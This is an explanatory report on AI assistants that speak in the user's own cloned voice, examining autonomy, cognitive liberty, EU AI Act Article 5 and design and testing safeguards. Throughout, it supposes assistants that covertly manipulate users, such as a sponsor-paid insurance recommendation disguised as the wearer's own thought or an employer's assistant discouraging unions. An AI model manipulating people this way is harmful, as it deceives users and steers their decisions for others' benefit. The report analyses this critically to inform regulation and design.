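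The most persuasive reply is that the assistant may serve someone else's interests. A November 2023 essay published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center describes a hypothetical assistant that whispers advice throughout the day and mainly serves its maker. One supplied by an employer might help workers concentrate while subtly encouraging them to work long hours and reject unions.

The objection that an assistant would serve the interests of those who profit from its advice is a prediction. Human advisers also have interests of their own, though people can at least recognise their advice as someone else's and discount it. The objection would not apply if nobody profited from the assistant's advice, but the worry about scale would remain.

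### Acting before the user does

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou argue in *The Intercepted Self* that a self isn't a fixed set of preferences that an assistant can discover and serve. On their relational view, people develop preferences through dealing with other people, objects and situations. An assistant that predicts what someone wants and acts first may therefore change how they would have come to want it, which Schiller and colleagues call interception. This concern applies even if the assistant has no hidden sponsor.

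Schiller and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tells users when to leave for a meeting. Without it, users might check the calendar, search their email for the address and look up the route. Skipping these steps saves attention and avoids distractions, but it also removes chances to make small decisions. Schiller and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's behaviour shapes their preferences, as well as the other way round. If so, people who follow an assistant's predictions may come to prefer what it predicted, which would make the predictions look more accurate than they were.

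Schiller and colleagues describe two ways this could go wrong. An assistant might keep serving a person's existing preferences, making it harder for them to realise they want something different. Or it might exploit how changeable people are by constantly adapting to keep them engaged. An assistant that still treated the insurance wearer as thrifty might recommend cheap plans long after they had started to worry about their health, while one that profited from engagement might keep giving them new reasons to reconsider.

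A human assistant could also anticipate what someone wants, but would have their own point of view. Schiller and colleagues argue that an AI assistant has none and responds from within the user's perspective. They think people come to understand themselves partly through how others see them. A spouse, for example, might ask why the user had suddenly become so relaxed about hospital bills. An assistant that says "I" in the user's own voice is poorly placed to ask such a question, although its maker could program it to challenge the user.

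This argument is plausible but has little evidence, and Schiller and colleagues call for more research. They also recall the story in Plato's *Phaedrus* of a king who fears that writing will make people dependent on reminders, a worry that few people share today. Unlike writing, though, an assistant can speak before the user has begun to think about a question.

The 2023 essay imagines people learning to pause before they speak to catch the assistant's cue. Researchers could test whether assistants weaken the habit of taking the initiative. They could give some people an assistant that speaks first and others one that waits for questions, then remove both after a few months and compare how many options each group considers without help.

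### An accurate and loyal assistant

Suppose nobody pays to influence the assistant, it has accurate information about the wearer's circumstances, and it recommends the plan they would have chosen after a day of careful reading. The wearer still mistakes its recommendation for their own thought. They lose no autonomy on Frankfurt's account if they endorse the motive, or on Christman's if they wouldn't have resisted the process that produced it. Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation unless somebody intended to hide the influence and exploit a weakness. But the wearer would still not understand their own decision, because they would be wrong about how they reached it.

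Frankfurt (2005) writes that people need to direct themselves, "or at any rate to believe that we are directing ourselves". Users who mistake an assistant's suggestions for their own thoughts still believe this. But many people would be upset to learn that they had been wrong for years about who was making their decisions, even if the decisions were good. This suggests that the belief is not all that matters. If it were, an assistant that went unnoticed would be better than one the user recognised.

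How much users would mind such an assistant influencing them probably depends on the decision. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do better. He feels this more strongly about choosing a career or deciding how to live. Few people take the same pride in comparing insurance plans, and someone who only wants good coverage may lose very little by letting an assistant guide the choice.

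The assistant would still have practical drawbacks. The wearer might overestimate their own judgement and, without the earbud, confidently advise a friend or compare next year's plans. They would also be unprepared if a new owner changed the assistant to put the wearer's interests second.

A person could sensibly let an assistant choose their insurance and still want to decide for themselves whether to change careers or get married. To keep to that arrangement, they would need to recognise which thoughts came from the assistant.

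## Cognitive liberty and what the law now covers

People who want to make some decisions without an assistant may also want a right to do this, enforceable against the assistant's maker. Cognitive liberty is the usual name for such a right. Its advocates have mostly written about drugs, brain implants and headsets, so how it applies to an assistant that speaks in the user's ear is less clear. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems, and several governments have passed laws on brain data.

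### From forced medication to brain devices

Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire popularised the term "cognitive liberty" in the early 2000s through their Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics. The group supported Charles Sell, an American dentist whom the government wanted to medicate against his will so that he could stand trial for fraud. In *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004), Sententia argues that people should not be forced to use drugs or technologies that act directly on the brain, or forbidden to use them as long as their behaviour doesn't harm others.

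The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel gave the idea a more precise legal form in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). Bublitz and Merkel propose a right to mental self-determination because criminal law protects people's bodies in detail but rarely their minds. They distinguish direct interventions, such as secretly drugging someone, from indirect ones, which people perceive through their senses. Indirect interventions are easier to justify because people usually have some control over how they respond to what they see and hear.

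In *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* (2017), Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno propose separate rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which protects a person's sense of identity. Nita Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) instead treats cognitive liberty as a broad right that includes mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination. A claim that a product violates "cognitive liberty" can therefore mean different things.

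### What a mistaken voice would infringe

Mental privacy protects people from others finding out what they think. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, describe a BrainCo headband, tried in some Chinese schools, that records electrical activity in the brain to tell teachers how well pupils are paying attention. The insurance earbud doesn't record brain activity, though its access to the screen may violate the wearer's ordinary privacy.

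The right to mental integrity protects the mind from harmful interference. Under Ienca and Andorno's definition, the interference must directly manipulate neural signals without consent and cause physical or psychological harm. The earbud doesn't meet this definition because its sentence reaches the brain through hearing, as a friend's advice would. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects "mental integrity" without defining it this way, so a court could interpret it more broadly.

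Of the parts of cognitive liberty, the earbud would most plausibly infringe self-determination. In Bublitz and Merkel's terms, the sentence it plays is an indirect intervention, which is easier to justify because the person keeps some control over its effect. But a wearer who mistakes the sentence for their own thought won't question its source, and so loses some of that control.

Mistaking an assistant's idea for one's own wouldn't by itself infringe this right. If someone remembers a chatbot's idea for a birthday party as their own, nobody has interfered with how they govern themselves. To establish an infringement, the insurance wearer would need to show that the assistant influenced a decision in a way they hadn't agreed to. Months of remarks about thrift might also threaten psychological continuity if they changed how the wearer saw themselves.

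### The right to use an assistant

Sententia's second principle supports people who want these products. Someone who thinks better with an assistant that talks in their own voice can object to a government ban. People who don't want one can likewise object if their employer requires it.

*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* extends this claim to restrictions on chatbots. In 2026, OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model, affecting an estimated 800,000 users, many of whom protested. The paper argues that critics treated the protests as evidence of unhealthy dependence instead of asking what the users had lost. It draws on Clark and Chalmers's extended-mind argument but doesn't rely on it. The paper holds that even if a chatbot only supports someone's reasoning, anyone who disrupts that reasoning should explain what they are doing, why it is justified and how users can contest it.

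This argument is stronger against a government ban than against a company that withdraws a product, because human rights mainly bind governments. A right to use an assistant doesn't normally oblige a company to keep supplying it. But a company that encourages people to rely on an assistant for years and then suddenly changes it may still be treating them badly.

The paper also argues that users are often better placed than anyone else to say whether a system extends their thinking or makes them dependent. This argument is reasonable when a user says an assistant helps them concentrate, but less reasonable when a user says an idea was their own.

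The two sides of cognitive liberty conflict less than they seem to. The insurance wearer can claim both a right to use the earbud and a right to keep the insurer from secretly influencing it. A rule requiring the maker to disclose sponsors would protect the second right without reducing the first. A ban on cloned voices would be harder to defend, because some users may want their own voice for the reasons Mirai's designers give. Allowing wearers to use such a voice wouldn't entitle anyone else to exploit it.

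Some people can't easily refuse an assistant. Erler and Müller discuss members of the armed forces, whose superiors could order them to use a brain device. An order to wear an AI earbud would raise a similar problem under Sententia's first principle, even though the earbud doesn't act directly on the brain.

### Whether existing rights are enough

Sceptics argue that new "neurorights" would duplicate rights people already have. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect freedom of thought. Governments can restrict how people express their beliefs, but the protection of thought itself is absolute. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that freedom of thought includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly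 altered.

Bublitz, who helped develop the legal idea of cognitive liberty, argues in *Novel Neurorights* (2022) that the newer proposals risk multiplying rights without adequate legal foundations, and that lawyers should develop existing rights instead. A new right also wouldn't settle which influences are impermissible. Teachers, preachers and advertisers all try to change what people think, so a court would have to distinguish their methods from manipulation whether it called the right "freedom of thought" or "cognitive liberty".

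Supporters of new rights reply that courts have seldom had to decide when an influence violates freedom of thought, so the existing right gives engineers little guidance. Because the protection is absolute, judges may also interpret it narrowly to avoid banning ordinary persuasion. A more specific right could allow exceptions and spell out who has to do what.

For assistants, the sceptics probably have the better argument. Lawyers can already invoke freedom of thought if a government uses an assistant to change people's beliefs. When a company does so, users mainly need rules that apply to companies and someone to enforce them. Calling the interest a neuroright wouldn't provide either, although it might persuade a legislature to act.

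### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind. Article 5(1)(a) has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025, and it applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU. Systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt, so the ban probably wouldn't apply to Mirai as a laboratory prototype, but it could apply to a commercial version.

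The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An AI system that someone sells, supplies or uses breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
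- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
- They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

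### Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive

A subliminal technique works without the person being conscious of it. *Recital 29*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains the ban, describes subliminal stimuli as ones "that persons cannot perceive". The European Commission's examples include images that flash by too quickly to notice and words hidden beneath other sounds. A cloned voice that says "I should take the cheaper one" at normal volume doesn't fit this description, because the wearer hears and understands every word.

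However, the European Commission also says that subliminal techniques can leave people unaware of "such influence, how it works, or its effects" on their decisions and opinions. A wearer who mistook the earbud's sentence for a thought would hear the words but not notice the influence. The Commission's examples include misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people don't notice another. On this broader reading, a clearly audible voice might count as subliminal. But this reading could also cover much ordinary advertising, and the Commission says the bans should be interpreted narrowly.

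A regulator could avoid this argument by calling the technique "purposefully manipulative". The Commission uses this term for techniques that are designed or objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases, psychological weaknesses or situation. The insurance earbud's technique would fit this description if the maker had cloned the wearer's voice to keep them from questioning a sponsor's advice. It would then matter much less whether the wearer could hear the voice.

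Suppose the assistant learned from sales data that people buy more insurance when it says "I" and speaks just after they sigh. The Commission would treat this as a possible violation even if no engineer had intended the manipulation. It makes an exception if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

The ban can still apply when people know they are being influenced, because Recital 29 also covers people who are aware of a technique but can't control or resist it. This could include users of something like the slanted autocomplete, if they couldn't resist it.

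A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as someone's friend or relative in a scam. The insurance earbud imitates the wearer's own voice, and the wearer knows this because they set up the clone. The sentence could still mislead them if the "I" made them think they had reached the conclusion themselves, but that would be much harder to prove than a hidden payment from the insurer.

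Recital 29 names machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality as technologies that could make manipulation easier, because they give more control over what a person perceives. These are only examples, so the recital doesn't exclude earbuds. The Commission imagines a game that uses a headset to detect players' brain activity and secretly trains them to reveal information such as bank details. Unlike that game, the insurance earbud influences people without reading their minds. The Commission adds that the ban doesn't target brain interfaces in general.

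### An informed decision

The ban applies only if the technique substantially reduces a person's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour.

The insurance wearer could read what both plans covered. But if the maker had hidden the insurer's payment and the reason for the voice, the wearer wouldn't have known how the assistant might influence them. That would help show that the decision wasn't fully informed. A regulator would also have to show that the technique changed the decision, so a wearer who would have bought the cheaper plan anyway has a weak case.

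Nobody can check whether the wearer would have made the purchase without the earbud, so the Commission borrows an approach from consumer law that requires only that a practice be likely to change people's decisions. Regulators would normally consider the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when the manipulation is highly personalised, they can consider a particular person instead. A maker therefore couldn't defend an assistant that exploited one wearer's fear of debt by showing that it wouldn't have worked on most people.

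Regulators would still need evidence that the technique works, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing advice in their own voice changes what people buy.

### Significant harm

Even if an assistant manipulates someone into a decision, Article 5(1)(a) doesn't apply unless significant harm is at least reasonably likely. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To judge whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe, widespread, long-lasting and reversible the harm is, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are.

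If the cheaper plan saves the wearer €300 a year but leaves them with a €20,000 hospital bill, the harm would probably be significant, especially if the assistant had access to their medical history and its maker could have foreseen the problem. If the wearer stays healthy, they save money, but a regulator could still act if the same advice was likely to harm others.

The table applies each condition to a version of the case in which the insurer secretly paid for the recommendation:

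| Condition | What supports a violation | What a regulator might struggle to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The maker hid the payment and used the wearer's voice to discourage questions | Why the maker chose the voice, if it also helps people remember advice |
| Distorted behaviour | The wearer bought the plan immediately after hearing the advice | That the wearer would otherwise have chosen differently |
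| Impaired decision | The wearer didn't know about the payment or how the voice might affect them | That this substantially reduced their ability to decide, when both plans were on the screen |
| Significant harm | The plan could leave some wearers with large hospital bills | That such bills were reasonably likely and the maker could have foreseen them |

The harm condition leaves several gaps. If an assistant persuades two million people to buy a plan that costs each of them €40 a year too much, they lose €80 million a year in total. That may not meet the condition, because although the Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, it also says that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case".

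The ban also doesn't treat a loss of autonomy as a significant harm in itself, although protecting autonomy is one of its purposes. If an assistant manipulated someone into buying the right plan, this would still be a harm under Susser and colleagues' philosophical account, but Article 5(1)(a) would probably permit it. An assistant that slightly shifted millions of people's political opinions might also fall outside the ban, because it would be hard to show that any of them had suffered significant physical, psychological or financial harm.

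One of the Commission's examples closely resembles Mirai. It is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and stop smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot isn't likely to cause significant harm, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. A prompt to put down a soda would probably be legal for the same reason, but a hidden recommendation for a sponsor's diet pills might not be.

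Consent can also make a difference. The Commission considers it acceptable for a program to teach a foreign language with subliminal techniques if it operates transparently and users freely agree to it. On this reasoning, a wearer can agree to hear advice in their own voice, but that agreement wouldn't cover a payment they didn't know about.

### Other EU rules that fill some of the gaps

Consumer law may help where the harm is too small for Article 5. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices and doesn't require significant harm, so it might cover the hidden payment even if each customer lost only €40. But it governs how businesses treat consumers, so it wouldn't help much if a political group paid an assistant to influence how people vote.

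The European Commission also points to the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires those who sell insurance to act honestly, fairly and in their customers' best interests. The insurer would have to follow it, and the assistant's maker might too if being paid to recommend plans made it an insurance distributor. The directive wouldn't protect a wearer who got the same sort of advice about a mattress.

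Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to inform people when they are interacting with an AI system. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers don't have to do so when it is obvious. The maker of an earbud could argue that it is obvious to someone who bought the device and recorded their voice for it. But buying and setting up the device would tell the wearer only that they own an AI assistant, not that it produced the sentence they just heard.

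The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that AI-generated content must also carry machine-readable marks. These could help an investigator trace a recording, but would help the wearer only if the device made them visible or audible.

### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the wording of Article 5(1)(a) stayed the same. The amendment added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the bans took effect on 2 December. They don't affect assistants that sound like their users.

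Before that, the European Commission had asked member states whether the list of bans needed to change. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) records that most of those present at the consultation saw no need, and nine confirmed this in writing. They explained that they had little practical experience on which to judge the bans, so their answers don't show that Article 5 already covers every harmful form of manipulation.

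The enforcement rules for the bans took effect only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans did. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement, and some have been slow to start. Member states were supposed to name a single point of contact by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026.

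Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. This will be of little use to wearers who think the advice was their own idea, because they won't suspect one. Authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, and they may need to do so for this kind of product.

### Laws on neurotechnology and neural data

Most other recent measures concern devices that record brain or nerve activity. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It asks governments to protect neural data and other data that could reveal a person's mental state, and it addresses manipulative uses such as some forms of marketing. AlterEgo might count as neurotechnology in the relevant sense because it detects the signals people produce when they speak silently, but an ordinary earbud probably doesn't.

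Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that technological development respect people's physical and mental integrity, with special protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. The wording could support a case about influence as well as data, but the best-known ruling so far concerns data. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that recorded his brain activity and stored the data on the company's servers. He didn't claim that the headset had influenced his thoughts. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the authorities to review the device.

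In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own in 2025. California's definition includes measurements of nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, so it might cover the signals that the AlterEgo device picks up from the face and throat. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, so it might not include them. Colorado protects neural data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person.

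None of these state laws governs what a device tells its user. They might protect the signals from Bradford Smith's brain implant, but they wouldn't prevent Grok from slanting the replies it offers him. They wouldn't apply to the insurance earbud at all, because it measures no neural activity.

| Measure | Collecting mental data | Influencing minds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Only as part of harmful manipulation | Yes, if significant harm is reasonably likely |
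| UNESCO recommendation | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |
| Chile's constitution | Yes, and the Supreme Court has applied it | Possibly, through the protection of mental integrity |
| Laws in Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut | Yes, with different definitions | No |

The emphasis on data makes sense for devices that read the brain, because a person can't easily change or hide their neural activity. It is a poor fit for assistants that need only a camera and a microphone to make a good guess about what the user is thinking. A developer that collected no neural data could comply with all these state laws and still design a voice that users were likely to mistake for their own thoughts.

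## How such assistants should be designed and tested

A developer can make an assistant harder to mistake for the wearer's own thoughts by changing its voice, wording and timing, or by keeping a record of its suggestions. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from people writing with AI on a screen, so designers of earbud assistants have to guess how much of it applies to their devices.

### Voice, wording and timing

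The simplest change is to give the assistant a voice that nobody could mistake for the wearer's. This should help the wearer recognise a suggestion when they hear it, and the source monitoring framework predicts that it would also help them remember later whose idea it was. The evidence is indirect. Carrera and colleagues gave writers the same AI functions through either a chat partner, a panel of tools or a "magic" button. Those who used the chat partner tended to think about ownership in terms of the ideas the AI had contributed. People may keep better track of what an assistant contributes when it seems like somebody else, but only 18 writers took part and the researchers did not test their memory.

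If the assistant spoke in a separate voice, wearers would lose any help their own voice gives them in noticing and remembering advice, and they might grow attached to the assistant as a companion. A separate voice also wouldn't stop the assistant from persuading them. The chatbot that openly argued about basic income changed many people's minds, even though it was obviously not the user.

The assistant can also address the wearer as "you". Mirai uses "I" to mean the wearer, while chatbots such as ChatGPT use it to mean the AI, which makes them seem more like a separate character. A ban on the word "I" would therefore be misdirected. "You should take the cheaper one" removes the ambiguity but may sound bossy and be easier to ignore. A question such as "What would each plan pay if you went into hospital?" might work better, though the assistant could still steer the wearer through its choice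 of questions.

A tone or vibration just before each remark would warn the wearer that the next sentence comes from the assistant, though it would also add an interruption each time. The Stream Ring already vibrates to confirm that it is listening, so this would need little new hardware. For screens, Zindulka and colleagues suggest distinctive colours, animations or ways of interacting while the AI generates text, to help users remember later which text came from the AI, but their experiment didn't test this.

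People who have just asked a question expect an answer, so an assistant that speaks only when asked gives the wearer a better clue than any tone that the words are the assistant's. But it can't help someone who reaches for a soda without thinking. A reasonable compromise is to let wearers choose the situations in which the assistant may speak first, and to exclude money, medical treatment and voting unless they add them. This limits unprompted influence, but someone who asks which insurance plan to buy can still get an answer that an insurer paid for.

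### A record of who wrote what

A provenance record shows which words or ideas came from the AI and which came from the user. Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, tested one with 13 published creative writers. Each writer worked on two short stories for 20 minutes each, with GPT-4 available for both. They used a text editor with a chatbot beside it for one story and HaLLMark for the other. HaLLMark coloured the AI's text orange, showed its share of the story in a chart, and linked passages to the prompts that had produced them. Writers could also mark a passage green if the AI had only influenced it.

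| Average result | Editor and chatbot | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the story written by the AI | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Prompts asking for new text | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Comfort with publishing the story under their own name (1–7) | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Usefulness for telling others how they had used AI (1–7) | 3.1 | 6.3 |

The writers asked the AI for new text about as often with HaLLMark as without it, but kept less of it unchanged. One said that watching the highlighted text and the chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". The writers had also read the US Copyright Office's policy on AI-assisted writing before the session, which may have made them keener to limit the AI's share. With so few writers, the result on publishing under their own name is uncertain, and the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap.

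Hoque and colleagues left AI text out of HaLLMark's count if the writer had since rewritten it. People are especially likely to claim an idea as their own after working on it, so the count misses the passages whose origin writers are most likely to forget. Writers could mark these passages green by hand, and did so for about 3% of their text, but they first had to notice the AI's influence.

Zindulka and colleagues recommend recording the source of ideas as well as wording, for instance by saving prompts and drafts together. They accept that such a record will always be incomplete, because an AI can shape people's thinking without their noticing. An assistant that speaks through an earbud could log each suggestion, when the wearer heard it, which of the wearer's goals it served and whether anyone had paid for it. If the wearer noted beforehand which plan they were leaning towards, they could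 then see whether the assistant had changed their mind or only agreed with them.

Hoque and colleagues didn't test memory, so it's unclear whether a record helps people remember or just gives them something to check. Checking the record would be enough for most purposes, if people think to do it. But someone confident that an idea was their own has little reason to check, so the software should show the relevant entries when the wearer returns to the decision.

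A log of years of private advice could expose a person's health, debts and doubts, so wearers should be able to keep it on their own device and delete it. The maker should keep a separate record of who paid for which recommendations. Users shouldn't be able to erase that record, and investigators should be able to inspect it. Logging can also have social drawbacks. Two of the writers who tried HaLLMark thought the tool might make people nervous about relying on AI too much, another feared that readers would nitpick, and a fourth didn't want readers to reduce the work to a percentage.

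### Slowing down important choices

A developer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 people revised sample admissions-test essays in Microsoft Word, with AI feedback shown either in a chat window or as comments attached to the relevant words. One participant said of the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." When correcting grammar and style, participants using the chat pasted an average of 199 words at a time, compared with 35 for the comments, and changed 22.5% of the document, compared with 6.8%.

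Participants felt more in control with the comments than with the chat and saw themselves more as the main contributor. They also found the work much more mentally demanding, rating it 81 out of 100, compared with 52 for the chat. Lou and colleagues consider this effort useful because it comes from thinking about each change. That is plausible, but the comments differed from the chat's replies in length as well as position. They averaged 29 words each, compared with 302 for the replies, so people may have thought harder because the advice came in small pieces.

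An insurance assistant could do something similar by linking each remark to the relevant line of the policy, for example that under the cheaper plan the wearer pays the first €5,000 of a hospital bill. The wearer would then judge several specific points instead of one conclusion. Few people would tolerate this for minor choices, such as which sandwich to buy, so designers should save it for decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

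The assistant could also wait before completing a purchase, perhaps until the next morning. Opinions that a chatbot has shifted can partly drift back over a few weeks. But waiting also gives people time to forget whose idea it was, so the assistant should keep a record of its advice and show it again when the wait ends. People also need a way to skip the wait, since enrolment may close at midnight and some medical decisions are urgent. The right length for the wait still needs to be tested.

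### One warning or hundreds

A consent screen is the cheapest safeguard for a developer to add, and probably the weakest, since users see it long before the advice. Warnings about slanted autocomplete failed even when people read them just before writing.

Explaining how an assistant works may not help either. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Everybody watched a video about how to use it, and half saw a version that also explained how it worked. The researchers planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. People who saw the explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions.

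Rismani and colleagues suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. They had expected the opposite, partly because of a pilot with eight people, in which flawed suggestions made up 11% of those the better-informed group accepted and 22% of those the other group accepted. Because the pilot and the main experiment conflict, they are too little to conclude that explanations generally do harm. But the main experiment doesn't support relying on an explanation to protect users, especially from slanted arguments, which are much harder to spot than spelling mistakes.

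The opposite approach is to mark every output. This could fail through habituation, in which people stop responding to a signal they meet often. A wearer who hears a tone before each of a hundred remarks a day might soon stop noticing it. Two writers who used HaLLMark for only one short session asked for a way to turn off its highlighting because it could become distracting over time. A developer would need to follow wearers for months to learn how quickly they stop noticing a tone.

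Constant marking could also lead people to disown their own ideas. Zindulka and colleagues' participants often credited the AI with their own ideas when it had only written them up. An orange highlight would encourage this mistake because it shows who wrote a sentence, not who had the idea. Separate marks for wording and ideas would help. Marks might also make people too confident that unmarked thoughts are their own. If the assistant recommends the cheaper plan on Monday and the wearer thinks of it on Tuesday, with no tone beforehand, they may take the thought as their own.

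A distinct voice avoids part of the habituation problem because the wearer can't hear the words without also hearing the voice. Designers could combine it with a record that wearers can consult, and reserve interruptions for sponsored advice and important decisions.

### People who speak through an assistant

Giving the assistant a distinct voice would be a poor safeguard for Bradford Smith, who speaks to other people in a clone of his old voice. He can see that the replies on his list come from Grok, so he is more likely to settle for a reply that is only close to what he means than to mistake one for his own thought.

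For people who speak through a device, the main safeguard should be that it says nothing until they approve it. They should be able to change a word, ask for other options or reject the whole list with a single action. The suggested replies should also differ in opinion. If a friend asks about a new tax, three polite ways of supporting it give the user very little choice. Software could also offer phrases the user wrote earlier alongside the AI's, which would make fluent replies more personal without giving the AI a larger role in them.

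An editable record would let users review a conversation when they had more time and mark a reply as what they meant, close enough or wrong. It should include the options they rejected, because a slant may be visible only in what the list of options left out. The user should decide who sees the record, because other people might use it to dismiss things the user said and meant. Writers in the HaLLMark study feared unfair criticism even though they could easily write without help. But before signing a will or giving evidence, a user might want to show exactly which words they had composed.

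Every extra step takes time, and in conversation a delay of a few seconds can be enough to lose one's turn. Lou and colleagues' participants found it tiring to judge suggestions one by one, even with a keyboard. Users could approve "thank you" or "please turn the light off" once for all future uses, while agreement to an operation should require careful confirmation. Studies of essay revision can't show which messages need confirmation each time, so designers should work this out with people who depend on these devices. If the same system began giving Smith private advice through an earpiece, he would have as much reason as anyone else to want it in a different voice.

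### A trial before release

Before selling an assistant that speaks in the user's voice, a developer should have independent researchers test it on people who didn't volunteer out of enthusiasm for the product. The trial proposed here combines published methods with some new ones. Researchers would ask people to choose between two invented insurance plans, with a small bonus that depended on how well the plan covered them. They would randomly assign each person to one of four groups:

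- advice in the person's own cloned voice ("I should take the cheaper one")
- the same words in a stranger's voice
- a stranger's voice that says "you" instead of "I"
- no advice

For each person, the researchers would also choose at random which plan to favour. People who heard no advice would then pick the favoured plan about half the time, however attractive either plan was. Let P be the share of a group that picks it. The effect of the disguise is

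P(own voice, "I") − P(stranger's voice, "you")

Suppose these shares were 70% with the disguised advice and 62% with the openly foreign advice. Chance alone would give 50%, so the openly foreign advice would have added 12 percentage points and the disguise another 8. Comparing both groups with the one that heard "I" in a stranger's voice would show how much of the 8 points came from the voice and how much from the wording.

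Tests should include some advice that goes against a goal the person stated at the start. Mirai's users want help that is hard to ignore when it supports their own goals, so extra persuasive power isn't always a fault, but it is one if it works equally well for a sponsor.

The trial has to be large. If the disguise had no effect, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 5 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 31 points, so a developer could report finding no effect even if the disguise changed one decision in four.

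The table separates the published methods from the new parts, and suggests results that should stop a release:

| Test | Published method | New here | Result that should block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution at the time | Random interruptions that ask what was in the person's mind | Asking whether they heard a sentence or thought it, including after silence | People claim the assistant's sentences as thoughts more often when it uses their own voice (blocks unprompted advice on important decisions) |
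| Source memory after a week | Zindulka and colleagues' memory test | Using it for spoken advice, and comparing voices | People falsely claim more of the advice when it came in their own voice (same restriction) |
| Choice under a planted slant | Random assignment to slanted suggestions or none | Comparing voices, and slanting some advice against the person's goal | The trial can't rule out that the disguise adds 5 points or more to advice against the person's goal |
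| Endorsement after disclosure | Disclosing an influence afterwards and letting people revise their choice | Showing them the log and a sponsor's payment | Disclosure makes at least 5 points more people switch plans than a second look alone |
| Noticing and stopping | Planted mistakes, as Rismani and colleagues used | Asking people to ignore the advice or switch the assistant off | People miss more bad advice, or find it harder to ignore, in their own voice, or can't find the off switch |

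The test that asks users in the moment whether a thought was their own or the assistant's includes some questions asked after the assistant has been silent. With these, researchers can calculate d′ to separate real confusion from a habit of answering "I thought it".

Zindulka and colleagues have published their software and materials, so a developer could adapt their memory test with little effort. The adapted test should keep the decoys, which are sentences that participants had never seen. Participants said they remembered working on about a quarter of these, so a test without decoys would make people's memories look better than they are.

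To test whether users still endorse a plan after disclosure, the researchers would show one group the log and tell them about a payment, then let them switch plans. A second group would get the same chance to switch without any new information, since some people change their minds just because they are asked again. The researchers should also ask those who kept the plan whether they would have resisted the advice if they had known, which matters on Christman's account of autonomy.

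Testers could check whether people notice bad advice by having the assistant recommend a plan that doesn't cover an illness the person had told it about. Another group would need an assistant without planted mistakes, to show how often people object to sound advice.

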